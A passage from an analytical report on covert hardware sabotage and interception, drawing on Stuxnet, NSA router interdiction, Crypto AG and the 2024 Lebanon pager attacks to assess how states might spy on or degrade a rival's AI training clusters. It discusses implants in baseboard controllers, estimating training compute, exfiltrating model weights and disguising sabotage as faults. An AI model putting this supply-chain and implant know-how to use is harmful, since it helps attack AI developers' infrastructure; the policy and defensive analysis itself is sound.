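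Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, looked at the same agency's data and concluded that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was not very effective. She focused more on what the plant produced than on what broke. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance had improved every year, including during the attack. She also argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran, because it led the country to protect its plants better while the rest of the world believed the program was in trouble.

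Both findings can be true. Most of the centrifuges that Iran disconnected had probably not been enriching uranium just before, since the number of enriching cascades in that hall stayed at six from November to January. Output from the whole plant rose over those months, as Albright's institute acknowledged in a February 2011 update. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) quotes the institute as calling the effect "significant" while accepting that Iran had kept adding to its stockpile.

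Rising output does not prove that there was no delay, however. Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster without the attack, and delay has to be measured against what would otherwise have happened. A rough calculation is possible. If a fraction f of a plant's capacity is out of use for t months, then:

delay in months = f × t

In June 2009, 12 cascades were enriching uranium in the damaged hall and about 18 in the oldest hall, for a total of about 30. From that November until at least August 2010, the damaged hall had only six. If sabotage was the sole reason, it removed a fifth of the plant's capacity, and a full year at that level would have reduced output by 2.4 months' worth of production. The loss would be smaller if the remaining centrifuges partly compensated by producing more, and larger if Iran would otherwise have started up its third hall, where more than a dozen cascades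 stood idle throughout.

Published estimates of the delay vary far more widely. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the security company Kaspersky Lab as suggesting five years or more. Langner puts it at two years, without showing how he got that figure. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, puts it at under three months. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whose *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* appeared in 2013, gives no number in the passage quoted by the Cato Institute, but says that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment.

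One reason for the spread is disagreement about how easily Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost. Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. These spares were probably installed but idle, because the two figures add up to roughly the IAEA's total. He argues that with so many in reserve, Iran would have lost no more than two years even if the attackers had destroyed every working centrifuge at once. Albright's institute was more concerned about raw materials. In an extract printed by Iran Times, it estimated that Iran might have enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. After the 9,000 in place and the 1,000 broken, that would leave enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, so the loss would have mattered more as Iran tried to expand.

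Other pressures on Iran also make it hard to isolate the effect of any one attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013) concludes that negotiations, sanctions, sabotage and military threats together had "at best delayed" the program. The stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The evidence best supports a delay of a few months in producing enriched uranium and a longer but unmeasured delay in expanding the plant.

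For AI hardware, too, the number of damaged machines would be a poor guide to the time lost. A developer with idle accelerators could swap them in, while one already using every chip it could get would be slowed immediately. If the developer was held up by a lack of electricity or an unfinished building, even heavy chip losses might cause no delay.

### Years of preparation

Stuxnet took years to plan. Aanonsen lists the CIA, the National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 among the organizations involved. Langner is convinced that the attackers tested their code on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed.

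Most of the money went to intelligence, according to Slayton. The attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers ran the plant, and much of that knowledge was in people's heads rather than on computers. Some of it may have come from defectors. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarizes a New Yorker investigation that links the operation to Iranian scientists recruited by the CIA. If Natanz was the target, as seems almost certain, the attackers also knew which frequency converters it used, which even the IAEA's inspectors did not know.

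Such detailed knowledge goes out of date. Langner points out that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade and how it grouped them, and either change would have made the pressure attack useless. Large AI clusters also change often, as operators replace parts and update software, so a saboteur who tailored an attack to one cluster would need a continuing source of information about it.

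Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Lindsay argues that such attacks are so complex that they slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, contrary to the common view that cyber weapons favor the weak. But an attack can still be a reasonable choice when it costs the attacker more than the target. As Slayton notes, both sides valued the nuclear program far more than anything they spent on attacking or defending it. A government that feared a rival's AI project as much might well accept a similar imbalance in costs.

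### Iran's response and the move to explosives

Iran's quickest remedy was to replace the broken centrifuges. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of Washington Post reporting, describes hundreds of new centrifuges arriving at the plant despite international sanctions. Because Iran made its own centrifuges, no foreign supplier could cut off replacements.

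Making equipment domestically did not protect Iran from sabotage, however. The Iranian company Fararo Paya made one of the two brands of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. A country that builds most of a system itself can also be vulnerable through the few parts it has to import. Iran had apparently written its own monitoring software for the protection system, but the system ran on controllers from the German company Siemens, and the early version of Stuxnet attacked those controllers.

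Switching suppliers may have helped more, perhaps by accident. Iran had bought frequency converters from several countries and changed suppliers several times. Albright and his coauthors suggest that the oldest hall at Natanz may have escaped obvious damage because it had too few converters of the makes that would trigger the malware. Mixed equipment is harder to maintain, but it makes a single attack less likely to work everywhere.

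Sanctions made it difficult for Iran to know whom it was buying from. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice president, said in January 2025 that sanctions forced the country to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory, and that Israel needed to infiltrate only one dealer. He cited a centrifuge platform that Iran's atomic agency had bought with explosives hidden inside.

Accounts differ on whether the explosives went off. Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) quotes Zarif as saying that his colleagues had detected the explosives, which suggests that the attack failed and that Iran inspected the equipment in some way. The Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* treats his remark as confirming earlier reports about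 explosions at Natanz. In 2021 an Israeli television program said that a saboteur had supplied a marble base for the centrifuges that was packed with explosives. On the same program, Yossi Cohen, the departing head of Israel's Mossad, all but admitted that his agents had carried out the attacks of July 2020 and April 2021. Zarif may have been describing a separate attempt, since he gave no date or place.

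These explosions did far more visible damage than Stuxnet. The July 2020 explosion destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. But nobody could mistake the explosions for ordinary wear, and Iran could respond immediately. Two days after the April 2021 blast, it announced it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

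Iran also retaliated for Stuxnet, though more slowly. Aanonsen cites scholars who argue that the attack led Iran's security services to invest in their own cyber weapons, and that they used data-erasing malware in 2012. Albright and his coauthors had warned in 2010 that hostile states might feel entitled to attack American infrastructure in return, perhaps with a modified copy of Stuxnet. Two decades of sabotage did not remove the pressure for open force either, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz.

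## NSA interception of exported network equipment, and the choice between spying and sabotage

Foreign services altered pumps and power supplies that Iran bought to make them break down. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has altered exported network equipment to read the traffic passing through it, so it wanted the equipment to keep working. Hidden access can often be used for either spying or sabotage, but a service that uses it for sabotage may soon lose the ability to spy.

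### Opened, altered and resealed

Most of what the public knows about these interceptions comes from *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (SIGINT means signals intelligence), a 2010 article in an internal NSA newsletter. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014. Der Spiegel published a version with fewer redactions in January 2015.

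The author, who ran the NSA's office for access and target development, describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to foreign targets and redirected them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, installed beacons (implants that contact the agency once the device is running). They then repacked the devices and sent them on to the original buyer. One photograph shows employees carefully opening a package, and another shows the "load station" where they added the beacon.

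In one case, the NSA knew that the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company, had ordered equipment for the country's internet backbone. After several months, a beacon in the equipment called back. Operators used the device to survey the network and discovered that the backbone also carried Syria's mobile phone traffic. They were soon automatically copying records of who called whom and from where. This gave them access to other mobile networks in the region and to a switch from which they could collect the calls themselves.

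The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a survey of the Snowden files, adds other cases. A 2013 slide describes how the NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer for an internet phone network that carried classified calls. Analysts also learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, which they expected to help with later shipments. France apparently had no need to intercept equipment that it supplied itself. From 2002 its foreign intelligence service provided Senegal's security services with computers and fax machines, and by 2004 it could read everything they processed, according to a source with indirect access.

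None of this is evidence of sabotage. The newsletter article describes only gaining access and collecting data. It praises interdiction for its ability to "pre-position access points into hard target networks", but that access is for intelligence, not for the later disruption that US agencies now warn about. The article also gives no number of shipments and mentions no failures, though a staff newsletter would be unlikely to include them.

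The files that The Intercept drew on date from 2007 to 2013, before AI training clusters became important. A page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki lists GPUs among the parts an enemy might alter, but only as a good place from which to read a computer's screen. Another passage, attributed to the CIA, expresses concern about tampered hardware "causing weapons to fail in times of crisis, or secretly corrupting crucial data". American officials had therefore considered sabotage through hardware, at least as a threat from others.

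### Cisco's protest and its decoy addresses

Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, recalls that the leaked photographs show NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, the American company that makes many of the world's routers. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014, two days after the article became public. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) quotes his letter: "We simply cannot operate this way." Chambers asked for standards of conduct that would protect national security without undermining customers' trust in American companies. Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reports that some customers in developing economies had already delayed purchases because of the scandal.

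Cisco also changed how it shipped some orders. According to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), the company's security chief, John Stewart, said it would send equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. An interceptor who could not tell where a router was going would have to tamper with all of them. Other customers picked up their hardware from a distributor in person. Stewart acknowledged that Cisco still loses control of a package once a carrier has it, but he thought most customers faced little risk, according to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*.

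Decoy addresses would work poorly for AI servers. A router can be shipped to an empty house, but an order of several thousand accelerators has to end up in one of the few buildings with enough power to run them, and an observer could often guess the owner. A manufacturer could make it harder to target one buyer earlier in the supply chain by waiting until the last moment to assign servers to customers, but this would not protect the servers on the final truck journey.

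Stewart also said Cisco had looked for spy chips in its routers and found none, but the company did not know what one would look like. The same uncertainty makes accusations of tampering hard to settle. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards sold by the American company Supermicro. According to The Intercept, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and Supermicro said an outside audit had found no such chips. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

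### Crypto AG

The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, so they had no need to intercept its shipments. The fullest account is the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation based on internal histories from both services. The two services bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership with the help of a law firm in Liechtenstein. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries.

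A cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. In the rigged machines, the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. This cut some code-breaking tasks from months to seconds. Friendly governments received secure versions. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they suspected the company of ties to the West.

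The owners wanted flaws that the usual statistical tests would miss and that Crypto could blame on human error if someone found them. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina became convinced that its machines had exposed its messages. Crypto's scientific adviser, who secretly worked with the CIA, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which German intelligence had secretly provided. At least half a dozen countries canceled or suspended contracts in the publicity that followed, but Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

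The arrest frightened the Germans, who sold their share to the CIA in 1993. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service also knew from that year on that the company was exporting weak devices, according to the Swiss Federal Council (2021). The CIA still kept the company until 2018, so the access lasted 48 years from the purchase.

It probably lasted so long partly because its owners used it only to listen. The machines delivered messages as their buyers expected, so no buyer had a string of breakdowns to investigate. This is an inference, and there were other reasons. Some governments never got around to replacing their machines, and, unlike an outside hacker, an owner can reassure customers.

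An episode in Syria supports the inference. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, made several trips to Damascus to deal with complaints about the company's machines, and while there he apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA suddenly could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto fired him in 1977. Sabotage is meant to make equipment fail, so it would also produce complaints, which could bring in an expert who ends the NSA's access.

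A government can also reveal that it is listening by acting on what it hears. In 1986 President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and grew more suspicious of its own.

Staying quiet to protect a source also raises a moral problem. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) raises the question of what US officials knew about the atrocities of South American dictatorships that relied on Crypto AG machines. The two internal histories largely leave this out, so it is unclear whether the US government ever let a crime go ahead to keep listening.

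### Using access before it disappears

Sabotage gives the victim a reason to look for the cause. If investigators find the implant, they will remove it and search for others, and the intelligence will stop. But waiting is also risky, because owners may replace equipment, update its software or never install it. Crypto once sold a large shipment of machines to Nigeria. Two years later, no intelligence had arrived, and a company representative found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

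A simple model helps to compare the two risks. Suppose that sabotage always ends the access, and that the access has a chance h of disappearing in any given month even if nobody uses it. Sabotage today makes more sense than sabotage in t months if:

S₀ > I + (1 − h)ᵗ × Sₜ

Here S₀ is the value of doing the damage now, Sₜ is its value in t months, and I is the value of the intelligence collected in the meantime. If h is 5 percent, the access has a 54 percent chance of surviving a year. Without counting the intelligence, sabotage would have to be worth about 1.85 times as much in a year to justify waiting. Good intelligence lowers that multiple, and if I is larger than S₀, waiting is always better.

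The assumption that sabotage ends access does not always hold when nobody notices the damage. A service that makes a machine slightly unreliable may be able to keep spying through it, which is one attraction of covert degradation. But the more the sabotage degrades the machine, the more likely the owner is to send someone like Frutiger to investigate.

War favors sabotage over spying because access loses intelligence value quickly once fighting starts. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) describes how Israel spent years building up intelligence on Tehran, partly through hacked traffic cameras and mobile networks. In February 2026, Israel used this intelligence to confirm a meeting at the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and then killed him. A cyber operation also disrupted phones near the compound so that his guards could not receive a warning. About four hours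 into the attack, Iran shut down the internet nationwide. Israeli sources said that such feeds become less useful in wartime anyway, because people abandon their routines. Israel therefore had little reason to save the access for later. It had similarly listened to Hezbollah in Lebanon through bugged walkie-talkies for years before using them as weapons.

Iran later claimed that American network equipment had failed during the strikes because of deep sabotage. Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* reports that Iranian state media named devices from Cisco and three other companies, and speculated about hidden firmware triggered by satellite or at a set time. The United States has confirmed that it disrupted Iranian communications but has not addressed this claim. Thubron points out in *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers*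 that the blackout that supposedly ruled out an ordinary hack also makes the claim nearly impossible to check. The claim is unproven, but the NSA's past interceptions make it easier to believe, and Chinese state media quickly repeated it as evidence of American backdoors.

Spying can also cause damage by accident. Snowden told Wired in 2014 that, according to an intelligence officer, the NSA's TAO unit had unintentionally cut off Syria's internet in 2012. He said TAO had disabled a core router at a major Syrian internet provider while trying to hack it remotely (Common Dreams, 2014). The hackers could not repair the router or cover their tracks, according to his account as quoted in Defense One's *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet* (2014).

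This account comes secondhand from one man. The NSA had not commented to Wired, according to Gizmodo. At the time of the outage, the Syrian government blamed terrorists and its opponents suspected the government, according to News Sniffer's *Snowden*, an archived news report. Emptywheel's blog post *NSA's Plans to Excuse Their Hacker Fuck-Ups* says at least three American internet security firms reported that Syria had cut its own connection, though its author was not certain the firms meant the same outage.

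If the story is true, the NSA escaped discovery partly because Syria was in a civil war and had plenty of other suspects. An AI company in peacetime would probably look harder for the cause, and it would have no way of knowing that the intruder had only meant to spy.

### How US law separates spying from covert action

American law treats spying and sabotage differently even when the same implant could do both. The U.S. Code (2009) defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to make a finding that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding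 must be in writing unless the matter is urgent, and the President must report it to Congress.

The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) contrasts this with clandestine activity, in which the government hides the operation itself. A clandestine operation needs no finding, although the government may have to notify Congress.

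The NSA would therefore not need a presidential finding to put a beacon in a Syrian router and collect phone records. It would normally need one to secretly shut down the network with the same beacon. Because the test is the operation's primary purpose, a spying operation that broke a router by mistake would presumably still count as collection. An implant installed for spying, but also with later disruption in mind, would be harder to classify.

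There is also an exception for traditional military activities, which the Congressional Research Service singles out as significant. According to its *Defense Primer*, the military authorizes offensive cyber operations in the same way as physical ones. In an acknowledged war, such as the one with Iran, US forces could probably disable a data center without a finding. It is less clear that the exception would cover years of secret interference with a rival's AI chips in peacetime.

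These rules make spying easier to start than sabotage, and they move the decision to sabotage from an intelligence agency to the White House. They offer the target little reassurance, because a target that discovers an implant cannot tell which authority it was installed under.

### Watching or slowing a rival's training run

There is no public case of an intelligence service watching a rival's training run from inside the hardware, but the way AI clusters work suggests what it could learn. Implants in enough of the servers' baseboard management controllers, which track power and temperature, could show when a run started, how many accelerators were working and how hard. That would allow a rough estimate of the computation behind the model:

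total operations ≈ number of accelerators × top speed of each × fraction of that speed achieved × running time

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if it ran at 40 percent of that speed. An analyst could compare this total with those of earlier models to estimate how capable the new one will be, although better training methods would make the estimate less accurate. An implant that could read the servers' storage would be much more valuable, because it might copy the developer's code, test results and eventually the model's weights. Power readings are small enough to get past a cap on outgoing data, but the weights of a leading model would be harder to send out because they may fill a terabyte or more.

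For most of a project's life, spying is probably a better use of such access than sabotage. A state that fears a rival's project may not know how far along it is, and good intelligence could show that the project is behind schedule or less dangerous than it looked. A state that is behind its rival can also copy what it finds. Sabotage during this period would risk these benefits for a delay that the rival has plenty of time to make up.

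Sabotage becomes more tempting when a state concludes that its rival is close to a model it cannot tolerate, but by then it may achieve less. If a training run crashes, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed for repairs. Secretly corrupting the calculations could set the developer back months, but only if the corruption began early and nobody noticed it. The state is therefore likely to get the evidence that would justify sabotage after the best time to start. Once training is over, the developer can copy the weights to other sites, so damaging the original cluster will not get rid of the model.

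Because AI clusters change often, access to one may also be short-lived. If a state had a 10 percent chance of losing access each month, it would have about an even chance of still having it after six or seven months. If it learned that the servers containing its implants were due for replacement, it might use the implants for sabotage while it still could, even if the rival was far from building a dangerous model.

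A saboteur that lost its access would struggle to find out whether the sabotage had worked. The saboteurs of Natanz could follow the damage in the IAEA's reports, but no international inspectors visit AI clusters. Without an informant or other source, the saboteur would not know whether the rival had restarted its training run at another site, and it might respond to that uncertainty with a more destructive attack.

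## The exploding pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria, most of them carried by people linked to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia and political party. Hundreds of the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had sold Hezbollah the devices through front companies that hid the agency's role. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu admitted in November that he had approved the attack, according to the Inquirer's *Israel PM Netanyahu says okayed Lebanon pager attacks*.

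The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024). Lebanon's government later put the death toll at 42, including at least 12 civilians. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024) reported that the dead included a boy, a girl and medical staff, and that about 500 people had severe eye injuries. In *Lebanon device attacks*, McMillan (2024) describes how ten-year-old Fatima picked up her father's beeping pager to take it to him and died when it exploded.

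### A product invented for one buyer

Hezbollah bought the pagers because it feared Israeli surveillance. Its leaders believed Israel could turn ordinary mobile phones into listening and tracking devices, and a pager is so simple that there is almost nothing to tap. A former Mossad agent using the name Gabriel says in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* that Mossad learned Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Mossad began developing its own version in 2022. The Taiwanese brand helped because Hezbollah would have distrusted equipment from Israel or its allies, according to The Washington Post (2024), whose account relies on anonymous officials.

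Mossad gained use of the Gold Apollo brand through a license. The company's chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, told reporters that a former employee and her boss, "called Tom", had approached him about three years earlier. He let them sell products of their own design under his company's name. Gabriel says that Mossad used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick Gold Apollo into the partnership. Hsu was not impressed by the pager they produced, the AR-924, but he put it on his company's website. He says he knew nothing about the plot.

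The AR-924 was bulky, and neither the pager nor its battery existed on the open market. Hezbollah checked what it bought, and a former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that a buyer who finds nothing about a product will become suspicious. The agents therefore invented a history for both. In September 2023 the pager appeared on the website of a nonexistent distributor that gave a Hong Kong address. Two online shops listed the battery later that year, and people on two battery forums discussed it as if they knew it. Gabriel says the fake advertisements worked so well that outsiders tried to buy the pager, and Mossad put them off by quoting high prices.

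Hezbollah received the offer from a saleswoman it already trusted, who had once represented Gold Apollo in the Middle East. Israeli officials and Gabriel say she did not know she was working for Mossad, but Reuters could not establish whether she knew. A person familiar with Hezbollah's internal investigation said she kept lowering the price until the group's procurement manager gave in, while Gabriel says the first batch was free. Mossad had avoided pricing the walkie-talkies too low because that might look suspicious.

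Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February 2024, and no alarm sounded. Israeli officials believe Hezbollah also took some apart. Elijah Magnier, a risk analyst who spoke to Hezbollah members, told Fortune (2024) that the pagers "functioned perfectly for six months". A Lebanese source told Reuters that Hezbollah noticed the batteries draining too fast. It apparently took this, the only visible symptom, for poor quality, and it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

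### Intercepted or made from the start

In early reports, US officials described an interdiction in which Israel intercepted a shipment of pagers and put explosives in them, according to Just Security's *Law of War Questions Raised by Exploding Pagers in Lebanon*. Israeli officials and the former agents later said that Mossad had made the pagers itself, although Reuters could not confirm where they were made.

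Unlike the NSA with its intercepted routers, Mossad had no delivery deadline to meet and no packaging to reseal. A buyer of intercepted goods can compare them with untouched ones, but Hezbollah had no clean AR-924 for comparison, because Mossad made every unit and sold them only to Hezbollah. If Hezbollah had asked Gold Apollo whether the pager was genuine, the company could truthfully have called it a licensed product.

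To make the goods itself, Mossad had to run a believable business for years and persuade Hezbollah to choose a product it had not asked for. Intercepting a shipment avoids both steps because the buyer has already ordered from a real supplier.

### Nine years of listening, then a rushed attack

According to The Washington Post, Mossad began slipping booby-trapped walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015. For nine years it used them to eavesdrop on Hezbollah while keeping the option of detonating them in a crisis. Detonating them ended that source of intelligence, whereas Israel lost no intelligence by detonating the pagers, which had no listening or tracking function.

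Fear of discovery influenced when Israel detonated the pagers. On 12 September Netanyahu met his intelligence advisers, who warned that Hezbollah was increasingly likely to find the explosives. JNS, a Jewish news agency, relays reports by Axios and Al-Monitor that Israel had planned to open a full-scale war with the pagers, but acted early after at least two Hezbollah members became suspicious. In April 2025 Netanyahu said that Israel had learned in the third week of September that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning, which would take a day, according to Ynet's *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*. L'Orient Today's *Eliminating Nasrallah 'broke the Axis of Resistance,' says Benjamin Netanyahu* (2025) reports that he also said Israel had bombed a scanner Iran sent to examine them, and that the offensive had been planned for a month later.

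Netanyahu had a political interest in looking decisive, since he had already boasted of overruling senior defense officials. But press reports from September 2024 support his main point, and the decision is easy to understand. If Hezbollah had a 90 percent chance of finding the explosives during a delay, waiting would have made sense only if a later attack was worth more than ten times as much as an immediate one.

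Acting early wasted much of the preparation. A second former agent told CBS News that Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000 of the walkie-talkies, but only hundreds exploded. Mossad had designed them for the vests that fighters wear in battle, and the ground war had not started. Netanyahu has said that most were still in warehouses. But once the pagers had exploded, Hezbollah was bound to examine its other equipment, so Mossad had little time left to use the walkie-talkies.

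Senior Israeli officers had warned that the attack could lead to a much wider war, and one political official objected to basing such a decision on "a toy". Israel did not tell the United States about the pagers beforehand. Ten days after they exploded, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hasan Nasrallah. Iran then fired about 180 missiles at Israel, and Israeli troops invaded southern Lebanon. If Israel had already planned the offensive, the pagers did not cause the war to widen, but the scan of three of them may have influenced the timing. The Washington Post also reports that the attack's success convinced Israeli leaders that they could dismantle Hezbollah.

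### Indiscriminate attack or precise sabotage

The UN experts quoted by OHCHR argued that the attacker could not have known who was holding each device or who was nearby. They said that setting off thousands at once without verifying each target would inevitably break the laws of war and could be a war crime. John Spencer of the Modern War Institute at West Point disagreed, calling the attack "a very precise sabotage" of equipment used for military purposes (Michigan Public, 2024).

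*Well, it Depends* (2024), by the Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, gives a fuller defense on Articles of War, a West Point legal blog. They argue that the pagers were lawful targets in themselves because Hezbollah used them for military communication, and that wounding the fighters who carried them added to the military advantage. If Israel expected 5 to 10 percent of the holders to be civilians, they write, the attack would be comparable to firing a barrage of missiles knowing that a similar share would miss. For them, the test is whether Israeli officials could reasonably and in good faith conclude that the vast majority of those hit would be lawful targets.

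That defense depends on who had the pagers. Cohen and Shany assume Hezbollah gave them mostly to valuable military operatives, since it bought only 5,000 for a force of about 30,000 fighters. But Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Hezbollah as saying the pagers belonged "to employees of various Hezbollah units and institutions", and Lebanon's foreign minister said most holders were administrators. Members with no combat role generally count as civilians. Hezbollah and the Lebanese government had reason to play down the number of fighters, but if even a third of the holders were civilians, the missile comparison would fail. The late handouts also make it unlikely that Israel knew who all the holders were.

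A separate dispute concerns whether the weapon itself was legal. Israel is a party to *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps and certain other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" if they are specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, invoked this ban after the attacks, according to JusticeInfo's *UN denounces Lebanon device blasts as violation of international law*. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in Britain's air force, provisionally concluded in Articles of War's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024) that the pagers broke the rule, although he thought Israel could probably assume that military pagers would be with their military users. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group saw a "strong basis" for finding a violation, according to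 Giacomo's *Israel’s Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (2024).

Cohen and Shany reply that an early draft of the rule exempted military equipment, so the ban may cover only objects with no military use. Gary Pattison, a Canadian military lawyer, reads it similarly in *Booby-traps and “Apparently Harmless” Portable Objects* (Articles of War, 2025). He adds that it applies to traps manufactured to resemble civilian objects, but not to existing objects that someone later rigs with explosives. On his reading, Israel could have avoided this particular ban by altering genuine pagers, though other rules would still have applied. Mossad also weakened Israel's case by advertising the AR-924 online as an ordinary commercial product, which makes it hard to argue that the pager looked like military equipment.

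### Booby-trap law and tampered chips

Article 7(2) would not cover an AI accelerator altered to run slowly or miscalculate, because it would contain no explosive. The accelerator would not be a booby-trap either, because the treaty defines those as devices meant "to kill or injure". The treaty's category of "other devices" includes those designed to cause damage by remote control or after a delay, as a chip that wrecks its own server might, but they must also be "manually-emplaced". Boothby takes this to mean that a person puts each one directly in position, which would exclude equipment delivered by freight. The treaty also applies only during armed conflict.

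Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, wants states to interpret "device" to include software and firmware. He accepts that the current definition of a booby-trap requires an aim to kill or injure, but in Articles of War's *Tripwires to Trojans* (2025) he proposes a definition of a cyber booby-trap that covers foreseeable harm to people, property and essential systems. Firmware that burned out a data center might meet the proposed definition, but firmware that secretly spoiled a training run probably would not, unless the loss of a model counted as harm to property.

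The general laws of war are more likely to apply. White notes that lawyers already treat cyber operations with destructive effects as attacks, so an operation that destroyed a purely commercial data center in wartime would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. An operation that only slowed the machines is harder to classify. In peacetime, the victim's most obvious complaint would be a breach of sovereignty, which Lebanon also alleged over the pagers.

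### Could a front company sell AI hardware?

A front company would struggle to invent a new AI accelerator, because only a few companies make leading ones and engineers around the world test and compare them. It could more easily sell refurbished servers, power supplies or spare parts, perhaps under a licensed brand. Confirming that the brand is genuine would not protect the buyer. Attestation has a similar weakness, because a front company that makes its own device can give it a valid signature. A buyer would do better to find out who owns the factory and to talk to other customers, which the AR-924 did not have.

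Fear of tampering can also push buyers toward a worse supplier, as it did with Hezbollah. An AI developer that drops a well-known manufacturer over a suspected backdoor has to find and vet a replacement, and a hostile state may have one ready. Buyers of smuggled accelerators are especially exposed because they already depend on middlemen.

Large developers that buy legally are in a much stronger position. They usually order standard equipment from the chip designer or a major server maker, and a single salesperson could not easily persuade them to switch to an unknown brand. Mossad needed to supply only 5,000 cheap devices to one organization, whereas a state that wanted to corrupt a large training cluster through a front company would have to win a contract worth far more and satisfy the developer's engineers as well as its purchasing department.

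The tampering with the pagers had to stay secret only until they exploded. Mossad saw the result immediately and did not need Hezbollah to mistake it for an accident. Covert degradation of AI compute has to stay hidden for as long as it does damage, so Mossad's method would better suit a state that wanted to disable a cluster suddenly and openly than one that wanted to slow it in secret.

The pressure to act before discovery would apply to either kind of sabotage. If a saboteur learned that a developer had sent a suspect server to an outside laboratory, it might trigger all its implants. A routine inspection could then set off sabotage during an unrelated crisis. Developers can reduce this risk by inspecting hardware on site, telling few people, and disconnecting suspect machines from outside networks before opening them. Disconnecting a machine would block a remote command but would not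 stop an implant set to a timer.

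## Silent data corruption in GPU fleets, and how to tell sabotage from faults

Whether a saboteur can pass damage off as ordinary faults depends on how often AI hardware fails by itself and how hard engineers look for the cause. Companies that train large models have published a good deal about both since 2021. Their engineers were trying to keep machines running rather than detect sabotage, but a sabotage investigator would have to start from the same records.

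### Crashes, slow machines and wrong numbers

Bad hardware can hurt a training run by crashing, by running slowly, or by producing wrong numbers that raise no alarm.

Crashes are the simplest failures to handle, because operators can restart from the last checkpoint, often without replacing anything. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites records from 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. Failures that a restart fixes leave investigators little to examine.

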